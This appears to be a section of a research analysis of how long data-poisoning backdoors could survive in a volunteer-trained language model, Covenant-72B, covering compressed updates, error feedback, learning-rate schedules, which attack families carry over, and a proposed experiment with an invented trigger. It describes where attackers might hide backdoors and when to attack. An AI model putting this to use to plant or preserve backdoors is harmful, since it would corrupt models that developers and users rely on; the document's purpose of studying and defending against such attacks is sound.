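Zhang and colleagues made backdoors last longer by placing them in weights that honest participants seldom update. In the 2018 network, many such weights were in the word embeddings, which made up 94% of all its weights. The embeddings in Covenant-72B have 2.1 billion weights (262,208 tokens with 8,192 numbers each), which is only 3% of the model.

AdamW can also move weights that plain gradient descent would hardly change because their gradients are tiny. It divides each weight's average gradient by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a tiny gradient that keeps the same sign can move the weight almost as far as a large one would. At Covenant-72B's highest learning rate, a steady gradient can change a weight by about 0.0036 in 30 steps. Honest training on a contributor's own machine may therefore leave few weights nearly unchanged.

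Compression could bring back weights that other contributors barely update. If 17 contributors all choose the same 64 weights in a block, only 1.6% of the weights change in that round, compared with about 23% if they choose independently at random. No other contributor's update would counteract an attacker's change to the remaining weights in that round. SparseFed's protection depends on the server choosing which weights to update, so it doesn't carry over to this setting, where the participants choose.

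Sarfi and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may improve a model partly by reducing interference between workers. If so, sparse updates might also reduce other workers' interference with a backdoor. The paper contains no attacks, so this is an inference from how well models trained without them.

Error feedback works against the attacker. Honest participants send the changes they have held back once they are large enough, so compression only delays the honest correction.

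Very small pushes may never be sent. The buffer loses 5% of its contents each round, so a steady push can build up to at most 20 times its own size. If a weight needs a total of T to be sent, a steady push below T/20 is never sent. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, is one example. At the highest learning rate, it shrinks a weight of 0.02 by about 0.000007 per round, so the total in the buffer can't exceed 0.00014. Uncompressed training would apply this pull to every weight, but SparseLoCo probably holds most of it back. A backdoor would then escape one of the few forces that act on all weights regardless of the data.

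The net effect depends on whether the same weights stay below the threshold for hundreds of rounds. If the validator randomly chose which weights participants send each round, no participant could concentrate its changes on weights that others don't change. But random choice would make the model worse. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests with about 3% of weights sent, it raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98.

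### Why lifespans in rounds don't transfer

Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 67 rounds in its main word-prediction test. In Covenant-72B, 67 rounds take about a day and make up 1.2% of the run. But a round ends when participants combine their results, and the organisers choose how much training happens before then. The 67-round result therefore doesn't show that any backdoor planted in the first 98% of Covenant-72B's training would disappear.

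Souly and colleagues followed their German backdoor through 3,000 steps of clean training, each on about 2 million tokens. The choice of unit greatly affects how this compares with Covenant-72B, since it equals 100 rounds when counted in steps but about 32 when counted in tokens.

The number of rounds a backdoor lasts isn't comparable even within one run. Covenant-72B's learning rate fell from 0.00012 to 0.000012 in the main phase, so by the end the same gradients would move a participant's weights only a tenth as far. A backdoor planted late could therefore last many more rounds than an identical one planted early, even if the same amount of weight change would erase either one.

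Comparing backdoor lifespans within the same federated experiment shows that rare triggers fade more slowly than common ones, and that a backdoor's placement can matter. But an organiser can't use these lifespans to work out how many rounds of clean pretraining would make a model safe. The count of clean rounds starts only once the attacker leaves or the validator stops accepting the attacker's updates.

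### The last rounds and the release

Unlike a phone keyboard's model, a volunteer-trained model will reach most of its users only after the run has finished, although Covenant-72B's organisers also published copies from earlier in training. To affect the finished model, an early attack has to survive much more pretraining than a late one.

Covenant-72B's closing phase used 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality data, which would take about 71 rounds, or 25 hours, at the usual batch size. The learning rate rose briefly and then fell quickly. The limit on update size follows the median update, so it should shrink as honest updates do, constraining even participants who edit their weights directly.

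In the last third of the main phase, the organisers also reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. This reduced the effect of every update, including dishonest ones, so an average contributor could move the model by 3.8% of its update per round, down from 5.9%.

The organisers then fine-tuned Covenant-72B without the participants' involvement. The first stage alone used about 9.3 million conversations (36,500 batches of 256). Souly and colleagues removed almost all of a backdoor from a Llama model with only 100,000 clean examples, but they had planted it during fine-tuning. Covenant-72B's fine-tuning also used a peak learning rate 24 times lower than its pretraining, and nothing in the description of the conversations suggests that they would contradict an invented trigger. Other backdoors have survived long sequences of clean training after pretraining, so it isn't safe to rely on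 fine-tuning to remove them.

Running the higher-quality phase on the organisers' own machines as well would be more dependable. That phase has about as many tokens as the fine-tuning they already did offline, so 29 billion tokens of trusted training would follow the last outside update instead of 14.8 billion. This might still not remove a backdoor, but it would prevent participants from attacking in the final rounds, which leave the least time for honest training to counteract an attack.

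### Which attacks carry over

The table applies these comparisons to a run designed like Covenant-72B. The first two columns of findings are partly inferences from its design, since nobody has tested these attacks on it.

| Attack family | What carries over | What fails | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement and boosting | Contributors can edit their updates | Free choice of size; an honest sum close to zero | How large a change a backdoor needs in a large language model |
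| Poisoned data with ordinary training | Contributors control their own training data | Dilution among hundreds of participants | Whether 5.9% of each round is enough |
| Updates within normal statistics | Honest updates point in many directions | Hidden updates; private and highly varied data | Whether recomputation can detect a backdoor reliably |
| Rare natural triggers | Ordinary tests seldom include the trigger | Honest data that almost never contains it | How strongly a few honest examples counteract it |
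| Invented triggers | No honest text contradicts them | None of the main assumptions | How long they last in large-scale pretraining |
| Backdoors in rarely updated weights | Most weights may stay unchanged in a given round | A model made up mostly of word embeddings | Whether the same weights stay unchanged for long |
| Repeated attacks | The attacker can renew a fading backdoor | Rare, random selection | How long the validator would keep accepting the attacker |
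| Attacks near the end | Little pretraining remains to weaken the backdoor | Immediate use of the model, if organisers fine-tune it first | Whether the backdoor survives that fine-tuning |

### An experiment on fading

The main unknown is how quickly honest pretraining removes a backdoor when contributors send compressed updates of limited size. A laboratory could test this without involving a live run by simulating 16 contributors on its own machines, each with a 6.25% share, and training the 178-million-parameter model that Sarfi and colleagues used.

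Each contributor would take 30 steps per round, with 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. A round would then cover 15.7 million tokens, and a run of 20 billion tokens would take about 1,270 rounds. By a rough estimate, the run would take 15 hours on one modern data-centre processor.

One contributor would add documents in which "florbish teacup" is always followed by a sentence about marmalade, and would otherwise train normally. It would switch to clean text halfway through. The experimenters would measure how often the trigger produces the marmalade sentence, both before the switch and as clean training continues. They would compare four versions of the run:

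- compressed updates with error feedback, as in Covenant-72B
- the same updates without compression
- central training on the same documents, with no separate contributors
- compressed updates with no poisoned documents, as a baseline

Three runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance. The backdoor might start stronger in one version than in another, so the experimenters should compare how long its success rate takes to fall between the same two levels, such as from 80% to 40%. They should plot the decline against clean steps, clean tokens and the sum of the learning rates to see which measure best predicts fading.

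If the backdoor lasts longer with compression than without it, honest participants are probably not updating some of its weights. If it fades at the same speed, error feedback is probably delivering the corrections that compression leaves out. A comparison with central training would show how much of any difference comes from dividing the work among contributors. The experiment needs no validator and no attempt to avoid detection, because it measures only what happens once a backdoor is in the model.

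Each run would end with a short phase of higher-quality data and then ordinary fine-tuning, with a measurement after each phase. Results from a model this small can't establish what would happen at 72 billion parameters, particularly since experiments on images and text have found conflicting effects of model size. Repeating the test with the 512-million-parameter model would at least show whether the backdoor becomes more or less durable as the model grows.
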